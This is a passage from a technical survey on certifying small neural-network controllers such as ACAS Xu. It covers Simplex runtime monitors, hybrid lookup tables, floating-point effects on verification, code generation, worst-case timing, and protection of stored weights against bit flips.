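When a proof fails or the network is too large to analyse, engineers can limit what the network does. The *Simplex architecture* pairs an untrusted, high-performance controller with a simple, trusted fallback. A monitor checks the vehicle's state or each command and switches to the fallback while the vehicle can still recover.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system on one embedded chip, an AMD Zynq UltraScale+. A hypervisor, a small program that divides the hardware between operating systems, separates the system into two parts. One part runs the neural network under Linux. The other handles the sensors, motor commands, monitor and fallback controller, normally under a real-time operating system. If the network crashes, is attacked or produces its output too late, the second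 part continues to control the vehicle.

The switching rule has to suit the system. One test system was a pendulum with a rotating arm that keeps its pole upright. The researchers used a Lyapunov function to compute a region from which the fallback controller can always rebalance the pole, and the monitor has to switch before the pendulum leaves that region. The other test system was a rover, for which they set limits on speed and on distance to obstacles. Switching back also needs care, because rapid alternation between two stable controllers can make the system unstable. One remedy is to return control to the network only when the state is well inside the safe region.

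For the robot, the monitor could be a single comparison. It accepts the network's speed if the measured distance minus that speed is at least 0.5. Otherwise the robot backs away at 0.5 metres per second. With sensor and speed errors of up to 0.25 each, this keeps the robot off the wall whatever the network outputs, so nobody has to verify the network for safety.

The safety argument now depends on the monitor. If readings arrive one second late, the monitor fails in the same way the network did at the start of this section. It checks a speed of 5.1 against an old distance of 10.4 and accepts the speed, although the wall is only 4.0 metres away. Engineers must therefore show that the monitor's condition is right, that its data are current, that the fallback controller works from every state where it might take over, and that the network's software cannot interfere with the monitor or the fallback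 controller.

This is still worthwhile because the monitor is a few lines of conventional code that engineers can trace to a requirement and test with meaningful coverage measurements. The monitor may also ease the limits on assurance levels. If it blocks every dangerous command, an applicant can argue that a network failure alone cannot cause the worst outcome, and develop the network to a lower level than the monitor. However, a cautious monitor reduces performance because it switches often, and the vehicle then behaves like its fallback controller.

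### Keeping part of the table

For ACAS Xu, the original tables can serve as the fallback. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed a hybrid that uses neural networks where they agree with the tables and falls back on stored table entries elsewhere. Before each advisory, a small check module looks up the current situation and selects which to use.

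The researchers found the disagreements before flight by dividing the inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it also appears in the table for that box. DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes. The complete solvers Reluplex and Planet took 48 to 63 hours on the rest. The hybrid stores the table entries for every box that failed.

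*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks in the two best designs take 122 MB and 218 MB, against at least 4 GB for the full tables, savings of about 97% and 95%. These network sizes look too high, since the 45 ACAS Xu networks take only 2.4 MB as 32-bit numbers. Pagetti (2023), who worked on the hybrid, gives 3 MB, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives about 3 MB. The stored entries take little memory. Damour and colleagues give about 4 KB for their two chosen designs, and Christensen and colleagues report 162 KB and 39 KB.

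These figures cover only 304,000 of the 36.8 million boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and no vertical separation. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are usually the worst case. If an applicant had to cover all 121 combinations of speed ranges and the same share of boxes failed in each, the entries would take at most about 20 MB, which is still a large saving. Solving would take eight to ten months on the same equipment, although many computers could share the work.

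Christensen and colleagues built a simpler version for two open-source systems modelled on ACAS X. They ran the networks on every point of the table's grid and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. The horizontal system took 4.76 MiB and the vertical one 222.83 MiB. In service, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, so its advisory always matches the table at that point. The researchers argue that checking every point replaces the statistical bounds on new inputs that EASA asks for in its guidance.

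A system that rounds to the grid and returns only the best advisory could store that advisory for each point, with no network to certify. At one byte per point, this would take 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the hybrids. Christensen and colleagues compare the hybrids' sizes with the 4 GiB table of the full ACAS X, which covers far more situations, and they caution that a production version would be much larger. They estimate that tighter storage would cut the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but a plain list at half a byte per point would take 17 MiB. The networks are justified in the 2021 design, where the proofs cover every situation inside a box and not only the grid points.

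In either version, the safety of the advice depends on the check module and the list of stored entries. If the list omits a box where the network is wrong, the module passes that situation to the network and nothing else catches the error. The list is also valid only for the exact network it was built for. If engineers round the weights to 8 bits after building the list, the network will disagree with the table in different places, and they must repeat the search on the quantized version.

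## Producing code that computes what was verified

The proofs in the earlier sections apply to a formula or an integer model of the network, but the vehicle runs machine code. Engineers produce that code from the stored network with several separate programs. Each program makes choices that the formula does not specify, and some of these choices change the results.

### From a stored network to machine code

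Training software saves the finished network in its own format. Engineers usually export the network to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that most verifiers also read. The file lists the layers, their connections, the weights and the number types. A code generator can turn the file into C code, which a compiler translates into instructions for the target processor. Alternatively, the processor can run an interpreter, a general program that reads the network's description and calls a prewritten routine for each layer.

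*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes networks at four levels of detail: the mathematical formula, the number format, the order of every operation, and the instructions and registers used to carry them out. Two programs that share only the formula can give different outputs.

| Step | What it settles | What can change the numbers |
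|---|---|---|
| Export to ONNX | Formula, weights, number type | Replaced operators; rules for overflow that the file does not state |
| Code generator or interpreter | Order of operations, algorithm for each layer | A different summation order; a faster but less accurate algorithm |
| Math library | Approximations of functions such as exp and tanh | Accuracy that differs between libraries |
| Compiler | Instructions and registers | Merged operations; extra precision in some registers; reordering |
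| Processor settings | Rounding mode, treatment of tiny numbers | Replacement of very small results with zero |

The first step is exporting the network to an ONNX file, which does not fully specify what the network computes. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the current definition of the language for writing properties, notes that ONNX still has no formal semantics, meaning no exact definition of what each operator computes. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that ONNX also does not fix the order of arithmetic operations. A working group is writing a stricter ONNX profile for safety-related systems, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) described this work as still at an early stage. Valot and colleagues always had to modify the exported file before their code generators would accept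 it. Engineers who modify the file should run the verifier on the modified version.

IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, requires addition and multiplication to return the exact result rounded to a representable number by a specified rule, but the C99 standard leaves the accuracy of these operations and of the math library to the compiler and library writers. A ReLU network avoids the library problem because it needs no exponentials or hyperbolic tangents, which is one more reason to prefer ReLU in a small controller.

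Compilers can also merge a multiplication and an addition into one *fused multiply-add* instruction, which rounds once instead of twice and so can give a different result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 2⁻¹²)² − (1 + 2⁻¹¹) evaluates to 0 with separate instructions and to 2⁻²⁴, the exact answer, with the fused one. The STM32F405 has this instruction, and GCC, a widely used C compiler, merges operations by default unless the user asks for strict standard C.

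### Sums that depend on order

The first section showed that the result of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ depends on the order of evaluation. The same is true of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic, where evaluating from left to right gives 0 because only 24 significant binary digits are stored. In 64-bit arithmetic this sum gives 1 in either order, so a check on an engineer's desktop computer can miss the rounding error.

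Much smaller rounding errors can make a property false. SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), is a cheap replacement for smoother activation functions, and in exact arithmetic it always rises with x. Manino and colleagues give a pair of 32-bit inputs for which it falls:

- At x = 15, the result is 15/16 = 0.9375 exactly.
- At x = 15.00000286, three representable numbers higher, the sum 1 + x lies halfway between two representable numbers. The processor rounds it up to about 16.0000038, and dividing by this slightly large number gives 0.93749994.

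The drop is only 6 × 10⁻⁸, but it makes the property "the output never falls as the input rises" false for this code. If the compiler keeps the intermediate sum in 64 bits, both inputs give 0.9375 and this counterexample disappears. Manino and colleagues checked 115 such textbook properties of math and activation functions, most of them by running every possible 32-bit input, and found that 29 were false.

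### Verified networks that misbehave in floating point

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether rounding can overturn a verified result in ordinary trained networks. They used two small image classifiers and MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on integer programming. For each of 32 images per classifier, they adjusted the brightness until the verifier could only just prove that small pixel changes would not alter the classifier's answer. They then searched for a permitted change that did alter the answer when the network ran on a real machine, using each of five implementations of the same layer type in a standard software library.

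Jia and Rinard made the implementations fail in 82 of 320 cases. Every implementation failed at least 8 times, and the one with the largest rounding errors failed 32 times. The researchers had chosen inputs with almost no margin, so the failure rate is weak evidence about typical inputs. The failures do show that a proof with a near-zero margin gives no guarantee about a floating-point program. Verifying a slightly larger set of inputs than the claim needs makes failure less likely, but Jia and Rinard stress that this guarantees nothing unless someone also bounds the rounding error.

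Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on precision or summation order, and every verifier they tested wrongly passed some of them. They call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and *practically sound* if its bounds contain whatever the deployed program outputs.

*On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) uses a sum to show how a program's output can fall outside the bounds of a theoretically sound verifier. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 2⁵³, because each 1 is lost to rounding. Adding the two ones first gives the exact answer, 2⁵³ + 2. A verifier that adds the ones first gets 2⁵³ + 2 as both its lower and upper bound. The verifier is theoretically sound because these bounds contain the exact answer, but a program that adds from left to right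 returns 2⁵³, which is outside them.

Szász and colleagues propose fixing one deterministic order of operations, precision and rounding rule for the deployed network, and having the verifier follow the same steps. This is hard on a graphics processor, where the order of additions can vary between runs. On a single-core microcontroller that runs plain loops, the order is already fixed unless the compiler changes it.

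Another solution is to bound the error for every possible order of operations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) notes that most soundness proofs assume exact real arithmetic. A method presented at the software engineering conference APSEC in 2024 replaces each floating-point operation with an interval wide enough to contain its rounding error. In February 2026, Szász described two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that allow for changes of order and compute correct bounds for the networks built to exploit them. The paper on them was still in preparation at the time.

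A short calculation bounds the rounding error in one neuron. An ACAS Xu neuron adds 50 products and a bias, so each term is rounded at most 51 times, whatever the order of addition. Each rounding changes a 32-bit floating-point number by at most one part in 2²⁴. Leaving aside overflow and extremely small numbers, the total error is at most about three millionths of the sum of the terms' absolute values. A verifier can add this allowance at every neuron, just as it adds the rounding terms in a quantization error bound.

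### The case for fixed-point arithmetic

Integer addition gives the same sum in any order as long as the register is wide enough. To confirm that a proof about an integer network holds for the code on the chip, a reviewer therefore has to check only a few explicit choices, such as rounding and clamping, whereas floating-point results depend on how every operation is ordered and rounded.

Some processors, however, offer additions that clamp at the limit, and their result depends on the order of operations. With a limit of 127, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 from left to right and 100 if the subtraction comes first. C also leaves the result of shifting a negative number to the right up to the compiler, and much integer code rescales its sums with right shifts. Shin's 8-bit networks gave different answers on processors with different integer routines, so the specification should name the routine as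 well as the weights.

Jia and Rinard suggest a compromise for floating-point hardware. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the floating-point error in the computed sum stays below 1/512, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 restores the exact sum. The step size only has to be large compared with the rounding error, which is easy to arrange for a small network.

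### Verifying the C code itself

A software verifier is a program that looks for bugs in source code or proves that certain bugs are absent. It models the arithmetic of the C code itself, so it could in principle prove a safety property of the generated code and make all the earlier questions about rounding unnecessary.

*NeuroCodeBench 2.0*, by Manino and colleagues, measures how close current tools are to verifying neural network code. It contains 912 C programs, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The network code comes from onnx2c and keras2c, which generate C for microcontrollers. The researchers know the right verdict for most programs in advance, because they designed the network to produce it or tested every input. They gave each of eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

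On average, the tools returned a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%. They reached no verdict on the rest. The table shows the averages by category.

| Category | Programs | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Math functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with a built-in limit on slope | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
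| Networks that encode logic puzzles | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Error-correcting recurrent networks | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Controllers trained by trial and error | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Networks that estimate probability density | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The most relevant category is the controllers, which balance a pole, fly in formation or dock a spacecraft using two layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC was the only tool to settle any of these 296 programs, and it settled 80. ESBMC made no mistakes on the full set, but its 162 correct verdicts were mostly on small programs. On the networks with limited slope, it completed proofs only for layers of four neurons, compared with 50 in an ACAS Xu layer, and all its verdicts on wider networks were counterexamples.

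Of the 225 incorrect verdicts, 215 were false alarms. In the other 10, a tool called PeSCo reported an unsafe program as safe. Many of the errors involved math functions whose source code the tools did not have. When the tools were given the source code of a standard math library, CBMC's incorrect verdicts fell from 121 to 25, while PeSCo's rose from 10 to 45.

The trend since 2023 is towards fewer errors but no steady gain in power. The first version, *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), had 607 properties and joined the annual software verification competition for its 2024 edition. Developers fixed many wrong results before that contest. Manino and colleagues, who also develop ESBMC, ran its yearly versions on the full set of 912 programs:

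| ESBMC version | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The high 2023 count was partly luck, because a faulty proof algorithm made the tool report "safe" far too often. The 2026 competition added the larger benchmark, which has had a more modest effect on the tools so far. Until the tools improve a great deal, they can check only an activation function or a very small layer, and engineers need another argument for the whole controller.

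The same work also tested ordinary networks by converting entries from the neural network verification contest to C and replaying the known counterexamples. In 206 of 208 cases, at least one counterexample also violated the property in the C code. Rounding therefore seldom reversed these verdicts, although the two exceptions show that it can.

### Generated code that people can review

The practical alternative is to produce C code simple enough for a reviewer to see that it computes the verified formula. ACETONE, a code generator from the French aerospace research agency ONERA and its partners, does this. According to ISAE-SUPAERO, the engineering school where ACETONE's first developer wrote a doctoral thesis, the method is to define each type of layer as a mathematical function, then generate equivalent C code.

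*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes how ACETONE reads a network from ONNX or several other formats, builds a list of layers and sorts them so that each one runs after those that feed it. The tool then fills in a C template for each layer and writes the resulting code in sequence into a single function. All arrays have a fixed size and place in memory. DO-178C reviewers can trace each block of code to one layer in the network file, although individual weights still trace to no requirement. The regular structure also makes it possible to bound the execution time.

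The 2026 version can divide the layers among several cores. It leaves the code for each layer unchanged, so using several cores does not by itself alter the order of additions within a layer. The new code copies data between cores and uses flags to make each core wait for its inputs. Four cores need 24 extra variables, and reviewers have to check that no core can read a value before it is ready.

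As with any code generator for airborne software, engineers must either review the output of ONERA's tool or qualify the tool under DO-330. SCADE, a commercial design tool for safety-critical software, has a code generator that is already qualified at level 1. Its users can rely on the generated C, but they must first express the network as a SCADE model. Valot and colleagues built one by hand for a recurrent network because neither of their open-source generators supported its layers. This is manageable for a small controller, but engineers must then check the hand-built model against the original.

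Engineers can compile the C code with a verified compiler such as CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source code specifies, including the order of floating-point operations. The proof does not cover assembling and linking the program. With an ordinary compiler, engineers can switch off optimisation, as Valot and colleagues did, or at least the options that merge and reorder arithmetic. This makes the code slower but keeps the instructions close to the source.

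### Comparing outputs bit for bit

Reviews can miss mistakes, so engineers also run the code on the target and compare its output with a reference. If the proof covers an integer network, a desktop program can compute the same integers, and the target's output should match them bit for bit. If the proof covers the real-valued network, no finite-precision program can reproduce it exactly, so engineers have to check that the target's output differs from the reference by no more than a proven error bound.

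The training software is a poor reference for a bit-exact test because its exact behaviour changes from version to version and, according to Valot and colleagues, would take a great deal of work to copy. Exact agreement is still possible in some cases. *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* (de Albuquerque Silva, 2021) reports a maximum error of 0 for a 16-layer ReLU network in 64-bit arithmetic.

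Valot and colleagues propose an error budget instead. One of their networks estimates a helicopter's weight with an average error of 0.053 on 4,288 test samples, and the designers allow 0.07. The average error cannot exceed that limit if no output differs by more than 0.017 between the trained network and the target. The strictest of their eight measures leaves a budget of 0.008. The generated C code, running on an NXP T1042 embedded processor, differed from the trained network by at most 7 × 10⁻⁷. In a simulation on a server, a 16-bit integer version differed by 0.0004, which is within the budget, and a 12-bit version differed by 0.02, which exceeds it.

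This budget preserves accuracy on the test samples. For a proved property, the budget is the property's margin. A difference of 7 × 10⁻⁷ would be negligible compared with the ACAS Xu margins of 0.001 to 0.006, but it would use up most of the smallest margin, 10⁻⁶.

### Choosing the test inputs

Valot and colleagues doubt that the data used to measure accuracy is enough to test an implementation, although EASA's guidance limits this check to the test set. Those samples represent normal operation, while coding errors tend to appear at extremes. ONERA's *ACETONE* repository includes a comparison on 1,000 inputs for a collision-avoidance network, which is a sensible start. A fuller set would include:

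- both ends of every input range and all combinations of them, which for five inputs is 32 points;
- inputs that bring a neuron's sum close to zero, where a rounding error can switch a ReLU on or off;
- inputs that drive each sum to its largest and smallest value, to expose overflow and clamping;
- inputs with the smallest margins or the smallest gaps between scores, which a verifier can help to find;
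- for each layer on its own, an all-zero input and inputs with a single 1, which show the bias and each weight in turn.

The last group catches swapped rows and columns. An ACAS Xu network needs 312 such runs to exercise all 13,000 weights, if the test reads each sum before the ReLU. Structural coverage does not ensure that every weight is exercised.

Some parts are small enough to test on every possible input. An activation function has one 32-bit input, and at 100 clock cycles per call the STM32F405 could run all 4.3 billion values in about 43 minutes. The same chip would need five or six minutes, not counting memory delays, to run an 8-bit ACAS Xu network on all 1.4 million input combinations that 4 fractional bits allow. If every output matched the reference, that would prove that the tested executable agrees with the reference on that input grid, barring hardware faults.

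### What a mismatch indicates

The pattern of the differences usually points to the step that caused them. Comparing the values after each layer shows where they begin.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Last digits differ on many inputs | Order of additions, fused instructions or extra precision |
| Differences begin at a tanh or exponential | A different math library |
| Integer results are one step off on some inputs | A different rounding rule at a rescaling |
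| Large errors on a few inputs with extreme values | Overflow or clamping |
| Almost every output is wrong | Swapped weights, wrong input scaling or a damaged file |
| The same input gives different outputs on different runs | Uninitialised memory, a timing fault between cores or a hardware fault |

Any mismatch in a bit-exact test, however small, means that the proof does not yet apply to the deployed network. Engineers can change the code or compiler settings until the outputs match, or change the reference to follow the target and prove the properties again. They can also bound the difference for all inputs and show that every margin in the proof exceeds that bound. Raising the test's tolerance until it passes is unsafe, because the outputs may differ by more on an untested input. Engineers have to repeat the comparison whenever the compiler version or options change, because the executable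 may change too.

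## Timing, memory and hardware faults on the processor

Code that matches its reference on every input can still endanger a vehicle if it finishes late. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (Pearce, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies a model race car that steers with a small neural network and must issue a command every 100 milliseconds. At its top speed of 2.4 metres per second, the car travels 0.24 metres in that time. If the network takes longer, the car acts on a command meant for an earlier position, and repeated delays can end in a crash. The paper therefore counts a late output as incorrect. A late output also breaks the timing assumptions of a closed-loop proof.

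### Bounding the running time

Worst-case execution time is a proven or justified upper limit on how long a computation takes on the target. Average speed is a poor guide to it. Pearce and colleagues ran the race-car network a million times on a Raspberry Pi 3B, both as plain C code and in TensorFlow Lite, an interpreter for neural networks. TensorFlow Lite was ten times faster on average, at 0.096 milliseconds against 0.98, but its slowest run took 2.27 milliseconds, while the slowest run of the C code took 1.40. These are only the slowest runs they observed, and slower ones could still occur.

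Static timing analysis gives a real limit by examining the compiled program without running it:

1. The tool maps every path the program can take.
2. It uses a model of the processor to find the longest time for each stretch of instructions.
3. It multiplies those times by the number of loop repetitions and adds up the slowest path.

Generated C code for a feed-forward network suits this method because the size of the network fixes every loop count. The only decision that depends on the data is the one in each ReLU, and the tool can assume the slower outcome. Suppose that a is the longest time for one multiplication and addition, b the extra time per neuron and c the extra time per layer. If layer i has n_i inputs and m_i neurons, the running time T satisfies

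T ≤ Σ_i [ m_i (a·n_i + b) + c ]

For an ACAS Xu network, this is 13,000a + 305b + 7c. An interpreter is much harder to bound because it determines its next step at run time and usually depends on an operating system.

### A time and memory budget

Pearce and colleagues compiled the race-car network for Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis, running at 50 MHz. The table compares their result with an estimate for an ACAS Xu network on the STM32F405. The estimate assumes 10 cycles for a, 40 for b and 100 for c, and ten passes a second for each of 30 intruders, or 300 passes a second in total.

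| | Race-car controller on Patmos | ACAS Xu network on the STM32F405 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the time limit | Static analysis | Estimate from assumed cycle counts |
| Multiplications per pass | 24,320 | 13,000 |
| Cycles per pass | 4.14 million | 143,000 |
| Time per pass | 82.8 ms | 0.85 ms |
| Memory for weights | About 97 KB at 4 bytes each | 14.2 KB, or 0.64 MB for all 45 networks |
| Deadline | 100 ms for one pass | 1 s for 300 passes |
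| Time used | 83% | 26% |

The race car has 17 milliseconds left for everything else, including reading its sensors. With floating-point arithmetic the limit rose to 3,235 milliseconds, in which the car would travel almost 8 metres at top speed. The researchers add that timing analysis of floating-point code is inaccurate, which is another reason to use integers.

The ACAS Xu network's activations need about 100 bytes of the chip's 192 KB of working memory, because the program keeps only two layers of them at a time. Running time is less certain. The deadline allows about 42 cycles per multiplication, and at the Patmos bound of 170 cycles the network would take about four times as long as allowed. De Albuquerque Silva reports an even higher bound of 29.3 million cycles for an ACAS Xu network on an unnamed processor, about 200 times the estimate above. Engineers therefore need a bound for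 their own processor and number format before they commit to a design.

### Caches

Reading data takes much longer when it is not in the cache, so a timing tool must assume the slower case when it cannot determine whether the data will be cached.

Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues, in *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, measured the effect on an 8-bit audio network with about 3 million parameters. On Patmos at 80 MHz, the network took 28.6 million cycles, while the proven upper limit was 64.4 million. The analysis tool could not predict the address of any data access, so it assumed 1.7 million cache misses, which account for 36.5 million cycles of the limit. Without these assumed misses the limit would be 27.8 million, so they explain nearly all of the gap between the limit and the measured time.

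The researchers conclude that the network meets its deadline, but that is doubtful. The measured run took 357 milliseconds to process one frame of audio, and at a typical sampling rate of 16 kHz a new frame would arrive every 16 milliseconds.

Rearranging the calculation can reduce running time and cache misses. De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, split matrix multiplications into blocks that fit the caches and used the processor's vector instructions. This cut the measured time of convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across an image, by 98% on average. Choosing the block size by formula reduced cache misses by up to 60%. For a network as small as ACAS Xu, engineers can avoid much of the variation in memory access time by copying the active network's 14.2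 KB of weights into working memory with a fixed access time.

### Memory shared between cores

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues do not analyse the delays that cores cause one another through shared memory. They add a margin to each execution-time bound instead, so the bounds are only as reliable as the margin. Dividing the layers of an image network among four cores lowered the bound by only 8% because two layers that must run in sequence make up 83% of the work. In the section with parallel branches, the bound fell by 46% and the measured time by 31%. Because the timing tool did not support the target processor, the bounds and measurements come from different processors, and the measurements cannot confirm the bounds. One layer took far longer than usual in one of ten measured runs.

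An ACAS Xu network has no parallel branches, so dividing its layers in this way would gain nothing. With four cores, it is better for each to handle different intruders, using its own copy of the weights in private memory.

*MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) presents a processor in which each core can reach only its own private memory, and a separate core copies data in and out on a schedule fixed at compile time. This leaves external memory as the only source of varying delays, and the schedule has to allow for its slowest response. Run times varied very little over 100 runs of a large matrix multiplication. Eight cores were the best choice, since sixteen were hardly faster. The researchers have not yet built a compiler for whole networks, and the method works for networks whose data flow depends on the input only if the schedule is built on extra assumptions.

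The design also relies on *timing compositionality*, meaning that adding up the worst-case times of the parts gives a safe upper bound on the total. Some fast processors lack this property because a delay can change the order of later instructions and cause a larger delay elsewhere.

### Accelerators and FPGAs

Graphics processors and other accelerators have undocumented scheduling and memory behaviour, so static analysis has no model of them to work from. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports ten timed runs of one network on an NVIDIA graphics processor. The runs took between 16 and 54 milliseconds, even though the generated code had no data-dependent branches. The first layer's time varied by only about 1%, so timing that layer alone would have missed the variation in the whole network. The researchers describe these processors as black boxes for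 which they cannot guarantee a worst-case execution time.

FPGAs can avoid this problem, since a designer can fix the number of clock cycles that each operation takes. *Optimizing Transformer Neural Network for Real-Time Outlier Detection on FPGAs* (2026) reports constant times of about 30 and 37 microseconds for two small models, roughly ten times faster than a laptop processor. The graphics processor was a poor fit because moving the data to it took longer than the whole calculation on the laptop processor. Not every FPGA design has a constant running time, however. The 8-bit detector of aircraft power faults in *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* (2026) took 6.9 milliseconds on average and 14.4 at worst. The researchers describe the worst case as tightly bounded, but it is a measured value and more than twice the average.

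### Measured times and proven limits

The table collects the published times in milliseconds.

| Source | Network and processor | Average | Slowest run | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Race-car controller, Patmos | – | – | 82.8 |
| Pearce and colleagues | Race-car controller in C, Raspberry Pi 3B | 0.98 | 1.40 | None |
| Cerioli and colleagues | Noise suppression, Patmos | 357 (single figure) | – | 805 |
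| Boniol and colleagues | ACAS Xu, BeagleBone Green | 0.51 | 16.4 | None |
| Boniol and colleagues | ACAS Xu, Kria KR260 | 0.20 | 1.40 | None |
| *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* | Power-fault detector, FPGA | 6.9 | 14.4 | None |
| *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* | Convolutional network, NVIDIA graphics processor | 24.3 | 54.0 | None |

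Boniol and colleagues ran their ACAS Xu networks on 10 million random situations per board. On the BeagleBone Green, 300 passes would take 0.15 seconds at the average speed and 4.9 seconds at the slowest. The shortest recorded run took 1.1 microseconds, which is too short for 13,000 multiplications on that board, so some recorded runs probably left out part of the calculation, and the true average may be higher.

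These results suggest the following comparison for a small controller.

| Option | Speed | Power | Evidence for a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-core microcontroller | Enough for a few hundred neurons | About 0.1 W | Easiest, since the loops are fixed and few things cause delays |
| Multicore processor | Higher if the work divides well | Watts | Needs a bound on interference between cores |
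| FPGA | Microseconds for small networks | Microjoules per pass in small designs | Good if the designer fixes every delay, but the circuit needs hardware assurance |
| Graphics processor or neural accelerator | Best for large networks | Usually watts or more | Hardest, since undocumented behaviour leaves only measurements |

For a network the size of ACAS Xu, a single core is the best starting point, because the extra speed of multiple cores is of little use if nobody can prove an upper limit on execution time.

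### Bit flips in stored weights

A proof also holds only if the weights in memory are the ones the engineers stored. Radiation or too low a supply voltage can flip a bit. Attackers can flip bits deliberately, for example by disturbing the clock or by Rowhammer, which repeatedly reads neighbouring rows of DRAM, a common type of main memory. A microcontroller that keeps its weights in flash is not exposed to Rowhammer. A flipped weight affects every run until the program reloads it, whereas a flipped activation in a feed-forward network affects only one run.

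The damage from a bit flip depends on the number format. In a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In an 8-bit integer, the worst flip changes the value by 128 steps, such as from 85 to −43. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that succeeded against floating-point networks almost 99% of the time, and work in which one well-chosen flip, on average, was enough to attack a quantized network. Quantization therefore limits the effect of random flips but does not prevent deliberate attacks.

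The choice of scale also affects how much a bit flip can change a weight. The two-neuron network from earlier sections has a weight of 11 sixteenths. If an 8-bit integer stores this weight as 11, one flip can turn it into 75, which raises the largest output from 0.742 to 3.24, above the limit of 0.75. With 4 fractional bits, the format covers values from −8 to almost 8, but no hidden weight exceeds 0.8. Fitting the scale to the largest weight would reduce the largest change a flip can cause from 8 to about 0.8.

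The bit-flip rate depends on the type of memory, the altitude and the voltage, so engineers need a measured rate for the actual chip. The 45 ACAS Xu networks occupy about 5 megabits at 8 bits per weight. At an illustrative rate of one flip per megabit every million hours, one aircraft would have a flip about every 200,000 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 10 hours a day would have one about every 20 days.

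### Proving that a network withstands flips

Most bit flips are harmless, but testing them one by one takes a long time. One ACAS Xu network with 8-bit parameters has 106,440 possible single-bit flips and about 2.2 million ways to flip up to four bits in one parameter. Each of these produces a slightly different network that would need its own proof.

Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier to check many bit flips at once. It treats one weight or bias as unknown, within ranges that cover every value the flips could produce, and propagates bounds through the network as an ordinary verifier does. If the property holds for a whole range, the network withstands all the flips that range covers. If not, the tool divides the range and repeats the check. For any parameters still undecided, an integer program either proves them safe or finds a flip and an input that break the property. The method is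 sound and complete. On 8-bit digit classifiers, the bounding step took about 15 hours of computing, compared with 488 for checking each flip separately.

The tool found a damaging flip in the ACAS Xu networks in 133 of 165 tasks, proved 14 tasks and ran out of time on 18. The tasks covered properties 3, 5 and 10, with up to one, two or four flips in a single parameter. Property 3, the head-on case, failed in 100 of 102 tasks, which is consistent with its small margins. However, the bounding step alone proved between 98.0% and 99.9% of the parameters safe, depending on the property and the previous advisory. Vulnerable parameters were more common in the early layers. A digit classifier with 100 neurons per hidden layer was much more robust, with 316 proofs and 10 failures in 360 tasks.

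BFAVerifier assumes that the program converts the stored integers back to floating point before calculating with them. A proof for an integer-only microcontroller would also have to account for the rounding of activations.

### Protecting the weights

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word so the hardware can repair one flipped bit and detect two. The usual codes need 7 check bits for 32 bits of data or 8 for 64, which takes 22% or 12.5% more memory. This is the simplest protection, but the chip has to support it.

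A checksum is a short number computed from all of a network's weights. The program recomputes it and compares it with a stored value, which takes four bytes per network. At an assumed 10 cycles per 32-bit word, checking all 45 networks once a second would take about 10 milliseconds on the STM32F405, or 1% of its time. A checksum only detects damage, and repairing it would require a second copy of the weights. Two copies would take 1.28 MB, more than the chip's 1 MB of flash memory, so the device would have to switch to a fallback controller.

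Triplication keeps three copies and takes a majority vote. Three copies of every network would need 1.9 MB. *Selective triplication* protects only the bits that matter most. Tripling the top two bits of each weight reduces the largest change that a single flip can cause in a weight from 128 steps to 32. It also adds 50% to the memory for weights and brings the set of networks to 0.93 MB, which leaves almost no room for the program. Engineers could instead triplicate only the parameters that BFAVerifier cannot prove safe. If these are 2% of the total, this adds about 4% more memory plus a list of their positions, but the list has to cover every property and input range that matters.

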